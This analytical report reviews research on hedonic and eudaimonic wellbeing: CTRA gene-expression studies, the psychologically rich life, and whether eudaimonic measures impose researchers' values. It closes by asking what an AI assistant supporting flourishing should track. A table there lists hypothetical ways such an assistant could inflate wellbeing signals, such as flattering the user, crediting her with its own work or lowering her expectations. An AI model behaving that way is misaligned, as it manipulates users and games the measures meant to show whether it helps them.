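In 2013, Fredrickson and colleagues claimed that hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing have opposite associations with the CTRA. By 2015, they claimed that eudaimonic wellbeing is associated with less CTRA expression and that hedonic wellbeing has no consistent association of its own. They acknowledged that the hedonic result had not reappeared consistently, but wrote that their findings converged with the earlier ones. They argued that the most consistent finding across both studies was that the balance between the two kinds of wellbeing matters more than the amount of either.

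Total wellbeing was unrelated to CTRA expression in 2013, but in the new sample people with higher total wellbeing had clearly lower CTRA expression. The coefficients for that sample imply that happier people also had less CTRA expression, unless eudaimonic wellbeing is held constant (0.09 − 0.51 × 0.74 = −0.29, again ignoring the other predictors).

Fredrickson and colleagues describe the eudaimonic association as consistent across three independent samples. The third was 107 adults in Vancouver who had answered 54 of Ryff's items. Those with higher total scores had less CTRA expression, but the study included no hedonic measure, so it can't show that eudaimonic wellbeing differs from hedonic wellbeing. So only the sample of 122 clearly supports the later claim by itself.

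The Vancouver results for individual scales raise some doubt about whether eudaimonia is responsible. Self-acceptance had the strongest association with lower CTRA expression, and personal growth was the only one of the six scales with no such association. With all six in one model, people higher in personal growth had significantly more CTRA expression. Ryff considered growth the closest of her dimensions to Aristotle's eudaimonia, and in Joshanloo's analysis it was the scale least related to feeling good, while self-acceptance was among the most closely related. The other four scales had similar associations with gene expression, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that eudaimonia matters apart from good feeling.

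A similar problem arose when the team divided eudaimonic wellbeing into psychological and social wellbeing. In the new sample, only psychological wellbeing had a significant association of its own, but in the combined sample only social wellbeing did. Fredrickson and colleagues explained that psychological and social wellbeing share more than 60% of their variation, so chance can determine which one appears to matter. They added that it may not make sense to treat the two as separate predictors. But hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing shared 62% of their variation in the 2013 study, so the same caution should apply to them.

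### Later studies

Two later papers also associate aspects of eudaimonic wellbeing with lower CTRA expression. In *Positive social relations, loneliness, and immune system gene regulation*, Lee, Chey and colleagues (2025) studied Korean adults using Ryff's scale of positive relations. In their first study, of 53 people with an average age of 72, those with better relationships had lower CTRA expression, even after adjustment for loneliness. In a preprint, *Social genomics, cognition, and well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Bateman, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) report a similar association for eudaimonic wellbeing.

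Cole co-wrote both papers, so neither is an independent test. Lee and colleagues also asked a different question, whether good relationships matter beyond the absence of loneliness. Neither paper settles whether hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing differ in their association with gene expression.

To settle that, a separate laboratory would need to publish its gene set, questionnaire scoring and statistical model before collecting data. It would also need a much larger sample, because the two scores are closely correlated. Even a clear difference would not show that either kind of wellbeing improves health. The 2013 and 2015 studies measured wellbeing and gene expression only once, and did not test how well participants' immune systems worked or whether they became ill.

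## Is a psychologically rich life a third kind of good life?

The disputes about survey structure, survival and genes all concern two kinds of good life, the hedonic and the eudaimonic. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate proposed a third. They argue that a life of varied, interesting and perspective-changing experiences can be good even if it is not especially happy or meaningful.

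Three invented people illustrate the contrast. Paul manages a garden centre, eats with his family every evening, takes them to the same cottage each summer and is content. Grace has taught deaf children for thirty years. The work is repetitive and wears her out, but she is sure it matters. Elif has been a ship's cook, a court interpreter and, briefly, an unsuccessful restaurant owner. She is often lonely and doesn't think her life has meaning, but she is rarely bored and has changed her mind about most of what she believed at twenty. Oishi and Westgate would disagree that Elif's life had gone badly, although a psychologist who measured only happiness and meaning would conclude that it had.

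Most people are less extreme than these three. Lifehacker quotes Oishi and Westgate as calling happiness, meaning and richness "three components or dimensions of the good life, rather than independent types of life".

A psychologically rich life needn't involve travel or money. In *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire*, Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2019) give the example of Renée, a poor, widowed concierge in a Muriel Barbery novel who gets her intense experiences from books. They argue that happiness depends partly on luck, such as living in a country at peace, and that not everyone cares about meaning. Psychological richness would give people who lack that luck or don't care about meaning another way to live well.

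Novelty alone does not make an experience psychologically rich. In *The psychologically rich life*, Besser and Oishi (2020) compare two students' experiences. One went to a professional wrestling show expecting fake violence, found herself moved, and came home with a different view of the wrestlers. The other saw a man studying shirtless in a lounge that wasn't particularly hot. This was odd, but she felt little and her views didn't change, so Besser and Oishi don't count it as a rich experience.

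### What the questionnaire measures

Oishi and colleagues gave 36 draft items to 203 American students twice, two weeks apart, and kept 17. People rate their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as these (paraphrased):

- I have had many novel experiences.
- I have plenty of stories to tell about my life.
- My life would make a good novel or film.
- On my deathbed, I would probably say that I had seen and learned a lot.
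- My life has been monotonous (reverse-scored).

Scores were stable over the two weeks, with a correlation of 0.80. Ratings by people who knew the students well correlated at 0.35 with the students' own, compared with 0.42 for life satisfaction and 0.30 for meaning.

But none of the 17 items mentions a change of perspective. The draft included "I have acquired different perspectives on life", but the researchers dropped it and an item about difficult experiences because neither loaded at 0.40 or more on a common factor in both sessions. The score therefore shows how eventful and interesting people find their lives, but not whether their perspective has changed, which the definition also requires.

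The four reverse-scored items also loaded inconsistently, at 0.46 to 0.65 among the students but only 0.19 to 0.28 in a panel of 1,562 American adults and −0.04 to 0.19 among 553 people in India. Someone who says their life is full of novel experiences should deny that it is monotonous, so loadings near zero suggest that many people agreed with both statements or weren't reading closely. Oishi and colleagues suggest that the panel members may have been less engaged, or that these items don't belong with the rest.

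They offer a 12-item version that leaves out these four items and one about having a dramatic life. It fits a single factor better, but it doesn't guard against people's habit of agreeing with statements. In the American panel, using this version raised the correlation between richness and life satisfaction from 0.48 to 0.53 and lowered the correlation between richness and Ryff's personal growth scale from 0.51 to 0.40. The life satisfaction measure used only positive statements, while the personal growth scale mixes positive and negative ones.

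### How distinct is richness from happiness and meaning?

Besser and Oishi asked 583 students how well each of 15 words, such as "comfortable", "purposeful" and "interesting", described their lives. A model with separate factors for happiness, meaning and richness fitted well (0.961 on an index where 0.95 is very good), and better than a one-factor model or any model that merged two of the three. Besser and Oishi conclude that some of the students led happy lives, others meaningful lives and others rich ones. A factor analysis can't show that, because the same three factors could appear if most students were high on all three or low on all three.

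Correlations show better how much richness overlaps with the other two. The table gives the correlations for the 17-item score in the four samples that Oishi and colleagues studied. For the students, the figures for satisfaction and meaning come from the first session.

| Sample | People | Life satisfaction | Meaning in life | Openness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American students | 203 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
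| Americans recruited online | 369 | – | – | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| American panel | 1,562 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Indians recruited online | 553 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

After correction for measurement error, richness's correlations in the panel rise to about 0.52 with life satisfaction and 0.61 with meaning, so it is clearly not the same as either. But among the students, life satisfaction and meaning correlated at only 0.38, and richness correlated more strongly with each of them than they did with each other in that sample.

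Ryff's personal growth is closer to psychological richness, with a corrected correlation of about 0.64. Oishi and colleagues reply that growth is about improving oneself, whereas a rich life can come from curiosity or unplanned events and may not improve the person living it. The correlation is low enough to allow for that difference. Still, as they acknowledge, most of their comparisons use meaning in life to represent eudaimonic wellbeing, so the evidence that richness differs from eudaimonic wellbeing as a whole is weaker than the evidence that it differs from happiness.

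The evidence from personality also helps to separate richness from happiness, but not from eudaimonic wellbeing. *Differing worldviews* describes openness to experience as the strongest predictor of richness among the Big Five personality traits, but extraversion had a higher correlation with richness in three of the four samples. Openness matters more to the argument because it is barely related to life satisfaction. With other traits and demographic differences held constant, its coefficient among the students was 0.26 for richness and 0.05 for satisfaction. However, Margolis and colleagues found that openness is also associated with eudaimonic wellbeing.

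Studies in other languages have found similar patterns. *The psychologically rich life questionnaire*, an Italian validation from 2025, supports measuring richness as a single factor, which correlates with happiness, meaning and satisfaction. *Psühholoogiline rikkus Eesti valimil*, an Estonian study, found that richness was associated with extraversion and openness. The Estonians who preferred a psychologically rich life to the alternatives reported the most life satisfaction, positive emotion and meaning, so unlike Elif, they don't seem to have given up happiness for it.

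In the Norwegian survey that Bjørndal and colleagues analysed, a question about whether life is mostly "full of experiences and rich" or "empty and boring" loaded at 0.49 on the life satisfaction factor and 0.35 on positive activation. This is weak evidence against a separate kind of wellbeing, because a factor needs several related items and the survey had only one question about richness. The word "empty" also prompts people to judge whether their lives are satisfying.

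### Obituaries, diaries and a semester abroad

Besser and Oishi had research assistants rate more than 100 obituaries from the *New York Times* of June 2016. Lives that seemed richer also seemed more meaningful (a correlation of 0.37) but less happy (−0.26). The second result conflicts with the questionnaires, in which people with richer lives were happier. People with obituaries in the *New York Times* are unusual, and the raters may have assumed that a dramatic life was an unhappy one.

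Berkessel, Ebert and colleagues (2025), in *Lives well lived*, studied a wider range of lives through 333 newspaper obituaries and 1,200 from an online gravesite collection. They again found that happiness, meaning and richness were related but distinct. Life events contributed mainly to richness, and negative emotion was associated only with richness. Oishi is a co-author, so the replication comes partly from the same team.

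Whether rich lives contain more unhappiness depends on how researchers ask. In the American panel, people with higher richness scores reported *less* negative affect (−0.28). Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, looked for the emotions that best predicted each score in samples of 158 and 435 people. Grief was the only emotion that marked a rich life in both. These results could both be true if people with rich lives have suffered particular losses but aren't gloomier in general.

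*Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being*, a 2025 study of health, links richness to more physical symptoms, more family concerns and a tendency towards isolation, but also to personal growth and confidence in coping. Satisfaction and meaning were associated with better health and closer relationships. A rich life may contribute to health and social problems, but illness and family trouble are also intense experiences that may have made these lives seem rich.

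Psychological richness differs more clearly from happiness in daily records. When 203 students kept a diary for 14 days, they were more satisfied on days with more free time but felt that days with less free time were richer. Taking a short trip best predicted a rich day, while partying best predicted both a satisfying day and a meaningful one.

Besser and Oishi also followed 43 American students through a semester abroad and compared them with 100 who stayed on campus. The groups began with similar scores for psychological richness, but by the end the students abroad scored higher (p = 0.017). Their satisfaction and meaning did not change. The students weren't randomly assigned, but the similar starting scores make it less likely that the difference arose because people with richer lives chose to go abroad.

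### Which life would people choose?

Oishi's team asked 3,728 people in nine countries to choose one of three ideal lives. They described the happy life in terms of comfort, enjoyment and stability, the meaningful life in terms of fulfilment and purpose, and the rich life in terms of interesting and perspective-changing experiences. Oishi and colleagues give the range of answers across the countries:

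| Ideal life | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% (Korea) | 38.5% (Singapore) |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

A forced choice shows only what people put first. Someone who wants richness almost as much as happiness gives the same answer as someone who doesn't want it at all, so the survey probably understates how many people value richness to some degree.

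Careless answers have the opposite effect, because a third of the people who choose at random will pick the rich life. Singapore's 6.7% could appear if 20% of respondents chose at random and nobody really preferred it. That much carelessness is possible, since in the American panel that answered the questionnaire, 23% of those who finished were excluded because of their answers to two attention checks. But half of the German respondents would have had to answer at random to produce 16.8%, which is hard to believe. A small minority of people probably do prefer a rich life to a happy or meaningful one.

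Oishi and colleagues also asked 1,611 Americans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28% said their lives would have been psychologically richer, as did about 35% of 680 Koreans. The researchers infer that these people would have liked richer lives. The percentages are less impressive than they look, because random choices among "happier", "more meaningful" and "richer" would give 33%. Also, a person who regrets turning down a job in Brazil may believe that taking it would have made her life richer without thinking that richness is what she most lacks.

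### A trait, a cause, or something other than wellbeing?

One objection is that the questionnaire measures personality, since open, outgoing people may find any life interesting. Oishi and colleagues reply that openness may lead people to seek new experiences but is not the same as feeling that one has lived richly. They can also point to the semester abroad, which raised richness scores within months. Other wellbeing measures are also linked with personality. Among the 203 students, personality and background together explained 41% of the variation in richness and 45% in life satisfaction.

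The results for age are harder to reconcile with the theory. Oishi, quoted in The Washington Post's *Is There Such a Thing As a Good Life*, compares happiness to a batting average, which rises and falls, and richness to career highlights, which accumulate. If so, older people should have richer lives, but in the American panel, aged 18 to 90, richness and age correlated at only 0.02. People may judge their lives against those of others their age, or forget much of what once seemed remarkable. But a stable tendency to find life interesting would also produce a correlation near zero.

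Richness might instead be a cause of wellbeing. *The effect of psychological richness on the meaning in life*, a study of college students, treats it as something that increases meaning. Besser and Oishi answer that rich experiences can be unpleasant and pointless and still be worth having. The semester abroad seems to support them, because students' richness rose while their satisfaction and meaning did not change. However, the students abroad ended only about 0.44 standard deviations higher in richness. If each standard deviation of richness raised satisfaction by half a standard deviation, they would have gained about 0.22 standard deviations in satisfaction. A comparison of 43 people with 100 would detect a difference that small less than a quarter of the time. Oishi and colleagues leave open the possibility that richness and meaning are two paths to a happy life.

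The third objection is that richness is valuable but is not wellbeing. *An Infectious Silver Lining* separates the two, describing a good life as one that can be desirable even when it is not going well. Kashdan, in *Psychological Richness*, argues that richness counts as a dimension of wellbeing only if it makes a life go better. He describes a draft paper, not yet peer reviewed, that reanalysed the original data. The draft accepts that richness exists but argues that psychologists embraced it before showing that the findings were stable and that older concepts couldn't explain them.

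Besser and Oishi answer that a rich experience is valuable because of what it is like for the person having it. Elif's years at sea were good *for her* because they absorbed her, not because they make a good story for other people. This brings richness closer to hedonism, since some philosophers define pleasure as any experience a person wants for its own sake while having it. By that definition, being gripped by a sad film is a pleasure. Besser and Oishi reply that people come to want such experiences because they are already valuable, and that many of the best are ones nobody had thought to want.

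Surveys can't settle that dispute. The questionnaire covers what a life has contained but doesn't measure whether the person is better off for having lived it, so Elif would get the same high score whether she was glad of her life or would have traded it for Paul's.

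## Do eudaimonic measures impose researchers' values?

Paul, the contented garden centre manager, might do badly on a eudaimonic questionnaire. Suppose he shares his neighbours' opinions, asks his father before any large decision, and has no wish to change. On a scale from 1 to 7, he scores 6 for positive relations, environmental mastery and self-acceptance, 4 for purpose, and 2 for personal growth and autonomy, an average of 4.3. A colleague who scores 5 on all six of Ryff's dimensions averages 5.0, and so appears to have more psychological wellbeing than Paul.

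Critics say that Paul, who understood the questions and isn't hiding any misery, loses points only because his life differs from the kind psychologists admire. Ryff, following Maslow, Rogers and Jung, decided that growth and independence are good for people, and Paul had no say in that decision. His low scores would simply describe him if the questionnaire were called an inventory of growth, independence and so on, but calling it a measure of wellbeing implies that he would be better off if he were different.

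### The 2008 critique and the replies

In 2008, the psychologists Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King argued that separating hedonic from eudaimonic happiness did more harm than good. They objected that researchers had no agreed definition of eudaimonia, which now has dozens of measures, and that the two kinds of happiness overlap and probably work together. They also considered it elitist to present eudaimonia as the deeper and morally worthier kind, as writers on the subject tended to do. They wanted researchers to study specific, well-defined components of wellbeing instead.

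Clearer definitions would answer the first of these objections but would not help Paul. He could learn exactly what he lacks from a precise definition of personal growth, but the definition would not give him a reason to want it.

Alan Waterman replied that the two kinds of happiness can be told apart even though they usually occur together. In his view, activities that develop a person's potential are nearly always enjoyable, but many enjoyable activities develop nothing. The two should therefore correlate highly, and the informative cases are those in which people enjoy themselves without fulfilling any potential. Paul also fares better under Waterman's theory than under Ryff's scoring, because the standard is each person's own potential. Paul's may lie in running a good garden centre and raising a family, though he could be wrong about where it lies.

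Corey Keyes and the philosopher Julia Annas replied in 2009 that ancient philosophers already distinguished feeling good from functioning well, and that the two are also distinct in survey data. Emory University quotes Keyes as saying that half of American adults "feel good but aren't functioning well", but the original MIDUS rule for flourishing can't produce that figure. Under that rule, people felt good if they scored in the top third on at least one of two emotional measures. If the measures were unrelated, 56% of people would do so. Because the measures are positively correlated, the real figure must be lower. About 18% of the sample were flourishing, so at most 38% could have felt good without functioning well.

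A different threshold could give half, but the critics could make the same complaint about any threshold, because researchers choose it. Keyes and Annas show that feeling good differs from scoring high on scales of functioning, which the critics could accept. Keyes and Annas mention the charge of elitism only in a footnote.

Ryan and Huta (2009), in *Wellness as healthy functioning or wellness as happiness*, defended eudaimonic research because its theories suggest hypotheses about which goals and ways of living are good for people, and draw attention to outcomes that subjective wellbeing (SWB) leaves out. They use SWB as an outcome themselves, but thought it was too early to make it the only one. They also didn't think it was elitist to ask how a good feeling came about, since clinicians do this routinely. For example, a psychiatrist whose patient feels wonderful needs to know whether the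 reason is a new friendship or the start of a manic episode.

That is a good argument for recording Paul's growth and autonomy as well as his happiness, and for studying what follows from that growth and autonomy. But it doesn't justify treating his low scores as a misfortune. The psychiatrist's patient will probably agree after recovering that something was wrong, whereas Paul may never think that about his own life.

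Kashdan has moved towards including eudaimonic components. In the framework he published with Disabato and colleagues in 2025, purpose and personal growth are parts of wellbeing, but Ryff's autonomy is not.

### Whose ideal is autonomy?

In *Situating Psychological Well-Being* (1999), the counselling psychologist John Chambers Christopher argued that every account of wellbeing depends on a moral vision, usually one that belongs to a particular culture. He warned that psychologists who forget this will mistake their own society's ideals for universal truths. They may then classify non-Western people, ethnic minorities and women as less psychologically healthy.

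His criticism applies most clearly to Ryff's autonomy scale, because people who rely on others for important decisions score low on it. In a society where adults are supposed to consult their parents and consider the family's reputation, many mature people would score low. Ryff and Singer themselves call autonomy "undoubtedly the most western" of the six dimensions in *Know Thyself and Become What You Are* (2008).

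The criticism applies less to self-determination theory's concept of autonomy, which is acting willingly. Paul asks for his father's advice because he wants it, so he could have plenty of autonomy in that sense and very little in Ryff's.

Ryff (2026) notes in *Eudaimonia as Personal Growth* that researchers now use her model around the world. She has long accepted that cultures differ in "what they consider the mark of a healthy individual", a phrase the University of Wisconsin-Madison quoted when she was planning a study in Japan. In *Exploring the Cultural Applicability of Ryff's Scales of Psychological Well-being*, O'Connell (2018) asks whether the scales apply in the United Arab Emirates. Factor analysis can answer only part of that question. If Emirati responses produced the same six factors as American ones, researchers would know that the items group together in a similar way, but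 not whether the respondents think that resisting social pressure makes a life better.

A similar problem arises within countries. In MIDUS, Americans with more education scored higher on Ryff's scales, especially on growth and purpose, which Ryff and Singer call the two pillars of eudaimonia. They infer that society gives some people fewer opportunities to make the most of their talents. But the same pattern would appear if the questions described the aspirations of graduates, who are more likely to see their lives as a process of learning and change. On the first explanation, people with little schooling lack something they need, while on the second they lack something that psychologists happen to value. Asking low scorers whether they want more growth would help distinguish these explanations, although people who have never had an opportunity may not know that they would want it.

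Ryff and Singer acknowledge eudaimonism's elitist past. They cite the philosopher David Norton, who points out that Greek thinkers denied slaves, and possibly women and tradesmen, the potential for excellence, and ranked everyone else's potentials. They respond by reporting high wellbeing among some people who have faced poverty or discrimination. These findings show that disadvantaged people can meet the researchers' standard of wellbeing, but not that they would have chosen that standard themselves.

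### Could health decide what belongs on the list?

Ryff and Singer also propose an empirical defence. They argue that if eudaimonic living is the right way to live, it should benefit people's health. In their study of older women, those with more purpose and personal growth had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol throughout the day.

Even if purpose and growth caused the lower cortisol, the argument would only replace one value with another, the belief that what is good for the body is what makes a life good. Many people would reject that belief, and someone may reasonably choose a demanding vocation that shortens her life. By the same test, cheerfulness would also count as a eudaimonic good if it turned out to protect the heart.

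Autonomy does poorly on this test. Ryff and Singer describe a study in which every scale except autonomy was associated with a pattern of brain activity linked to a lower risk of depression. Among the very old Germans in Schilling and colleagues' study, those who felt more autonomous died sooner. Both findings may be due to chance, but even a solid finding of this kind wouldn't convince most people who prize their independence that they should give it up.

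A more promising idea in Ryff and Singer's paper is Aristotle's principle that virtue lies between excess and deficiency. They warn against pursuing self-realization at great cost to others and against wasting one's talents through too much concern with duty, and they ask how much purpose is too much. The questionnaire can't be used to answer that, because a higher score always counts as better. Someone who never takes anyone else's opinion seriously can get the highest possible score for autonomy. A scoring system based on Aristotle's principle would penalise both Paul and this person, and researchers would have to say openly how much of each quality they think is right.

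### The values in subjective wellbeing

Diener left eudaimonic criteria out of his model because they impose an observer's values. But he and his predecessors also had to choose a standard, and they chose pleasant feeling and satisfaction. Replication Index distinguishes three senses in which a measure of wellbeing can be subjective:

- People report on themselves. Ryff's scales are subjective in this sense too.
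- The result depends on individual temperament and goals, so that marriage, for example, makes one person happy and another miserable.
- People decide for themselves what counts as a good life.

Measures of positive and negative affect are subjective in the first two senses but not the third. Following the philosopher L. W. Sumner, Replication Index therefore classifies hedonism as an objective theory of wellbeing. Under hedonism, everyone's wellbeing depends on their balance of pleasure over pain, whether or not they accept that criterion.

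The tired hospice director could therefore make the same complaint about a mood scale that Paul makes about Ryff's. She thinks a life should be useful, but her sadness lowers her score. The mood scale's imposition may be less serious, however, because nearly everyone prefers feeling well to feeling ill, other things being equal, while many people see nothing good in resisting convention. A standard that most people accept as part of a good life needs less defence, though it is still imposed on those who give it little weight.

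Combining affect with life satisfaction requires a further judgement about how much weight to give each. Replication Index gives an example with two hypothetical people. A scores 5 for positive affect, 5 for negative affect and 9 for life satisfaction, while B scores 8, 2 and 6. B feels much better, but A is more satisfied with life. If researchers add life satisfaction to positive affect and subtract negative affect, A gets 9 and B gets 12. If they count life satisfaction twice, both get 18, and with any greater weight A scores higher. Diener's model doesn't specify the weights, so the data can't determine whether A or B has more subjective wellbeing.

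Life satisfaction used alone comes closest to neutrality, since A and B each apply their own standard. But it still assumes that each individual is the proper judge of his or her own life. Christopher's criticism extends to this assumption, which is characteristic of individualist cultures. In some traditions, a person's family or religious community has a say in whether that person is living well. The wording also favours some ideals over others. An ambitious scientist who regards satisfaction as complacency will give herself a low score, however well her life is going by her own standards.

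### Letting people judge and making them right

There are two reasons for asking Paul how satisfied he is. One is respect for him, since it's his life and a survey researcher has no right to overrule him. The other is the theory that his life is going well *because* he judges that it is. People often move from the first to the second, but someone can accept the first and reject the second. A doctor may respect a patient's decision to refuse treatment and still think it is bad for the patient.

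The difference between judgement constituting wellbeing and being only evidence of it matters when people are mistaken. Suppose Paul's satisfaction depends on his belief that his children are happy, but one of them is being bullied and has told nobody. If his judgement constitutes his wellbeing, his life is going well until he finds out, but if it is only evidence, his life is already going less well than he thinks. Tiberius and Li explain in *Happiness* that philosophers still dispute whether wellbeing is a subjective state or an objective condition. The dispute would make no sense if wellbeing meant the psychological state of happiness.

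The philosopher Daniel Haybron gives another reason not to treat life satisfaction as the final measure of wellbeing. People can be satisfied with their lives because they value gratitude, or because they think complaining is weak. A man who has lost his health and most of his friends might sincerely report that he is satisfied because he believes in making the best of things. His answer expresses an attitude he endorses, but it is weak evidence of how well his life is going. Haybron gives more importance to people's emotional condition, including moods they may hardly notice.

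Sumner's own theory tries to deal with such cases by requiring that people's satisfaction be informed and autonomous. Satisfaction based on false beliefs, or produced by indoctrination, doesn't count in full. So a theory designed to leave the standard to the individual still requires a form of autonomy, though a much weaker one than Ryff's. Paul meets the requirement as long as he could have questioned his upbringing, even if he decided to keep everything he learned from it.

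Valerie Tiberius's proposal goes furthest towards respecting Paul's judgment of his own life while allowing that he could be wrong. In her view, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's own values, provided that those values are reasonably stable and informed. Paul values being a good father, so a teacher who tells him about the bullying can show him that his life is going less well by his own standards. A psychologist who tells him that he has stopped growing shows this only if he cares about growth. The proposal has more trouble with people who have learned to value too little, such as a woman brought up to think that her own interests don't matter. An objective theory can directly imply that she is missing something, whereas Tiberius has to argue that she would come to value herself more with more information or experience.

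Concluding that this woman would be better off with an education does not by itself give anyone the right to force one on her. Whether a life could be better and whether others may interfere in it are separate questions. Critics often fear that eudaimonic theories invite paternalism, but a government that maximised measured happiness could be just as paternalistic.

### What do people outside psychology think?

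If eudaimonic measures reflected only researchers' values, other people should care little about the qualities these measures assess. In 1998, Laura King and Christie Napa tested what ordinary people think makes a life good. They showed 104 students and 264 adults from the community a work questionnaire supposedly filled in by a stranger. The answers varied in how much happiness, meaning and money the stranger appeared to have. Participants then rated how desirable and morally good the stranger's life was.

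Both happiness and meaning raised the ratings, while money mattered relatively little. The students thought that people who had all three were especially likely to go to heaven. So people other than researchers also considered meaning part of a good life. (King later co-wrote the 2008 critique.) But the study provides no support for the rest of Ryff's list, since the participants did not judge growth or autonomy. They were also all Americans judging strangers' lives. People may admire meaning in others but still choose happiness for themselves, which was the most common choice in Oishi's survey of ideal lives.

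Later experiments suggest that even the everyday concept of happiness contains a moral judgement. In five studies published in 2017, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues asked people whether various characters were happy. Participants were less willing to call immoral characters happy than morally good ones, even when their feelings were equally pleasant. Academics, including those who study happiness, showed the same pattern. Phillips's team found evidence against several simpler explanations, such as a belief that bad people secretly feel worse.

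These results weaken the claim that SWB is just what people ordinarily mean by happiness, but they don't show that psychologists should measure something else. A concept can be useful in research because it is narrower than the everyday one. To find out whether cruelty makes people miserable, for example, a researcher must be able to measure a cruel person's mood without lowering the score because the person is cruel. The experiments also concern morality, whereas Paul's growth and independence are not moral matters. Most people who would hesitate to call a contented slaveholder happy would presumably not hesitate to call Paul happy.

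### Consultation, weights and separate scores

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova accepts that the science of wellbeing cannot avoid values. She calls a statement such as "volunteering improves wellbeing" a *mixed claim*, because it reports an empirical relationship but the meaning of "wellbeing" depends on a judgement about what is good for people. She thinks such claims can still be objective enough for science if researchers state their value assumptions, check whether these are controversial, and consult the people the research affects. She and colleagues have tried this with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship, by working with its staff and people who have experienced hardship to define thriving.

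Consulting people answers the complaint that nobody asked Paul, but a group can impose its values as easily as an expert can. If each country in Oishi's survey had adopted only the ideal with the most votes, Elif would have been judged by someone else's standard in every country. Lay judges may also be more moralistic than psychologists. Consultation works best for a measure with a limited purpose, such as evaluating a charity's services, where the people affected are an identifiable group and can discuss what they want from it. For an international survey, it is less clear whom to ask or how to settle disagreements.

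Personal weighting would avoid majority rule by letting each person decide how much each component counts. Suppose Paul rates the importance of Ryff's dimensions from 0 to 5, giving 5 to positive relations, 3 each to mastery and self-acceptance, 1 to purpose, and 0 to growth and autonomy. His weighted average is (5 × 6 + 3 × 6 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 4) / 12, or 5.8, up from 4.3 before.

The weights can also hide a loss. A lonely man who scores 2 for positive relations and 5 for everything else has an unweighted average of 4.5. If he persuades himself that friendship doesn't matter and gives it a weight of 0, his average rises to 5.0, although he is no less lonely. Tiberius's condition that values should be stable and informed is meant to exclude such cases, but it is hard to check with a questionnaire. Asking for the weights on several occasions would at least show whether they change when things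 go badly.

Disabato and colleagues define wellbeing as "personally valued" fulfillment, which implies that the weight of each component differs from person to person. But the general factor they use to represent wellbeing can't reflect these differences, because a factor model gives each component the same loading for everyone. Paul's lack of growth would lower his estimated score as much as the same lack would lower the score of someone who longs to grow.

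The simplest remedy is to report the components separately and not call their total "wellbeing". Readers could then see that Paul has close relationships, manages his life well and shows little interest in change, and draw their own conclusions. The choice of components still wouldn't be neutral, because religious devotion or honouring one's parents would be left out if nobody had written a scale for it. Four of Ryff's scales would also still overlap. But autonomy is the most distinct of the six, so researchers can leave it out where people don't regard it as a good, with less risk of discarding something the other scales measure.

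## What should an AI meant to support flourishing track?

The disagreement about what to measure matters more once a system acts on the measurements. A low score for personal growth on a questionnaire doesn't change the life of Paul, the contented garden centre manager, but an AI assistant that chose its replies to raise that score might try to change him.

Suppose Leila, a first-year mathematics student, has spent two hours on a proof due at midnight. She is tired and asks an assistant to write it for her. Leaving aside whether her course allows this, the assistant could write the proof, give her a hint about the step where she is stuck, or decline. She will probably go to bed relieved if it writes the proof, whereas with a hint she may stay up for another annoying hour and understand the method by the end.

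### What each model would record

The table shows what a system could track for Leila under each model. A combined system would also need a rule for weighing the hedonic and eudaimonic scores.

| Model | Signal | Time scale | How a system could raise it without helping her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | Her mood after the conversation | Minutes | Flatter her and do whatever she asks |
| Hedonic | Her mood during the week | Days to weeks | Ask mostly when she is likely to be relaxed |
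| Hedonic | Life satisfaction | Months | Persuade her to expect less |
| Eudaimonic | How capable and self-directed she feels | Minutes to days | Praise her, or credit her with the assistant's work |
| Eudaimonic | New proofs she completes without help | A week to a term | Set easy problems, or drill her on the test questions |
| Eudaimonic | Scales of purpose and personal growth | Months to years | Tell her repeatedly how much she has grown |
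| Combined | All of these | Minutes to years | Raise whichever score is easiest and let others fall |

Even a eudaimonic self-rating could be higher in the short term if the AI writes the proof for Leila, because she may feel capable after handing in good work, whoever did it. Her unaided work is a measure that is harder to inflate, but it measures skill, which a hedonist would deny is part of wellbeing.

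Experiments with students show that the time scale of measurement matters. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. According to *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), guardrails that made the chatbot behave more like a tutor reduced this loss. In that paper's own experiment, on proof-writing, students given earlier access to AI support got higher homework marks, but their scores on a midterm taken without AI did not differ significantly from other students' scores.

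How students use the assistant also matters. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) measured what students retained a week after losing access to AI, and the results differed between those who had used it to extend their own work and those who had used it to replace that work. Leila is asking for help that would replace her own work.

A system that tracks both hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing still needs a rule for combining them, and that rule can decide what help Leila gets. Suppose it predicts hedonic and eudaimonic scores from 0 to 10 for each option, giving 9 and 3 for the full proof, 6 and 7 for a hint, and 2 and 4 for declining. With equal weights, the hint wins by 6.5 to 6. If the hedonic score gets 60% of the weight, the full proof wins by 6.6 to 6.4. A rule that excludes any option scoring below 4 on either scale would leave only the hint, whatever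 the weights.

### Would tracking mood be enough?

If people who feel good also function well, a system might track mood, which is easy to measure, and expect good functioning to follow. How well this could work depends on the correlation, r, between hedonic and eudaimonic scores. If the relationship is linear, options chosen for scoring 2 standard deviations above average on the hedonic measure will average 2r standard deviations above average on the eudaimonic one.

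The table uses three correlations from earlier in this report: the 0.96 from Disabato's team, Joshanloo's average of 0.47 among three factors, and the 0.16 between pleasure and reward in White and Dolan's daily episodes. The last column assumes the scores are normally distributed.

| Correlation | Average eudaimonic score of the chosen options | Share of them below average on the eudaimonic score |
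|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1.92 | Almost none |
| 0.47 | 0.94 | 14% |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 37% |

The 0.96 correlation comes from comparing people with one another. Leila's assistant is choosing what to do for one person, so the correlation doesn't show that tracking mood alone would be almost as good as tracking both kinds of wellbeing.

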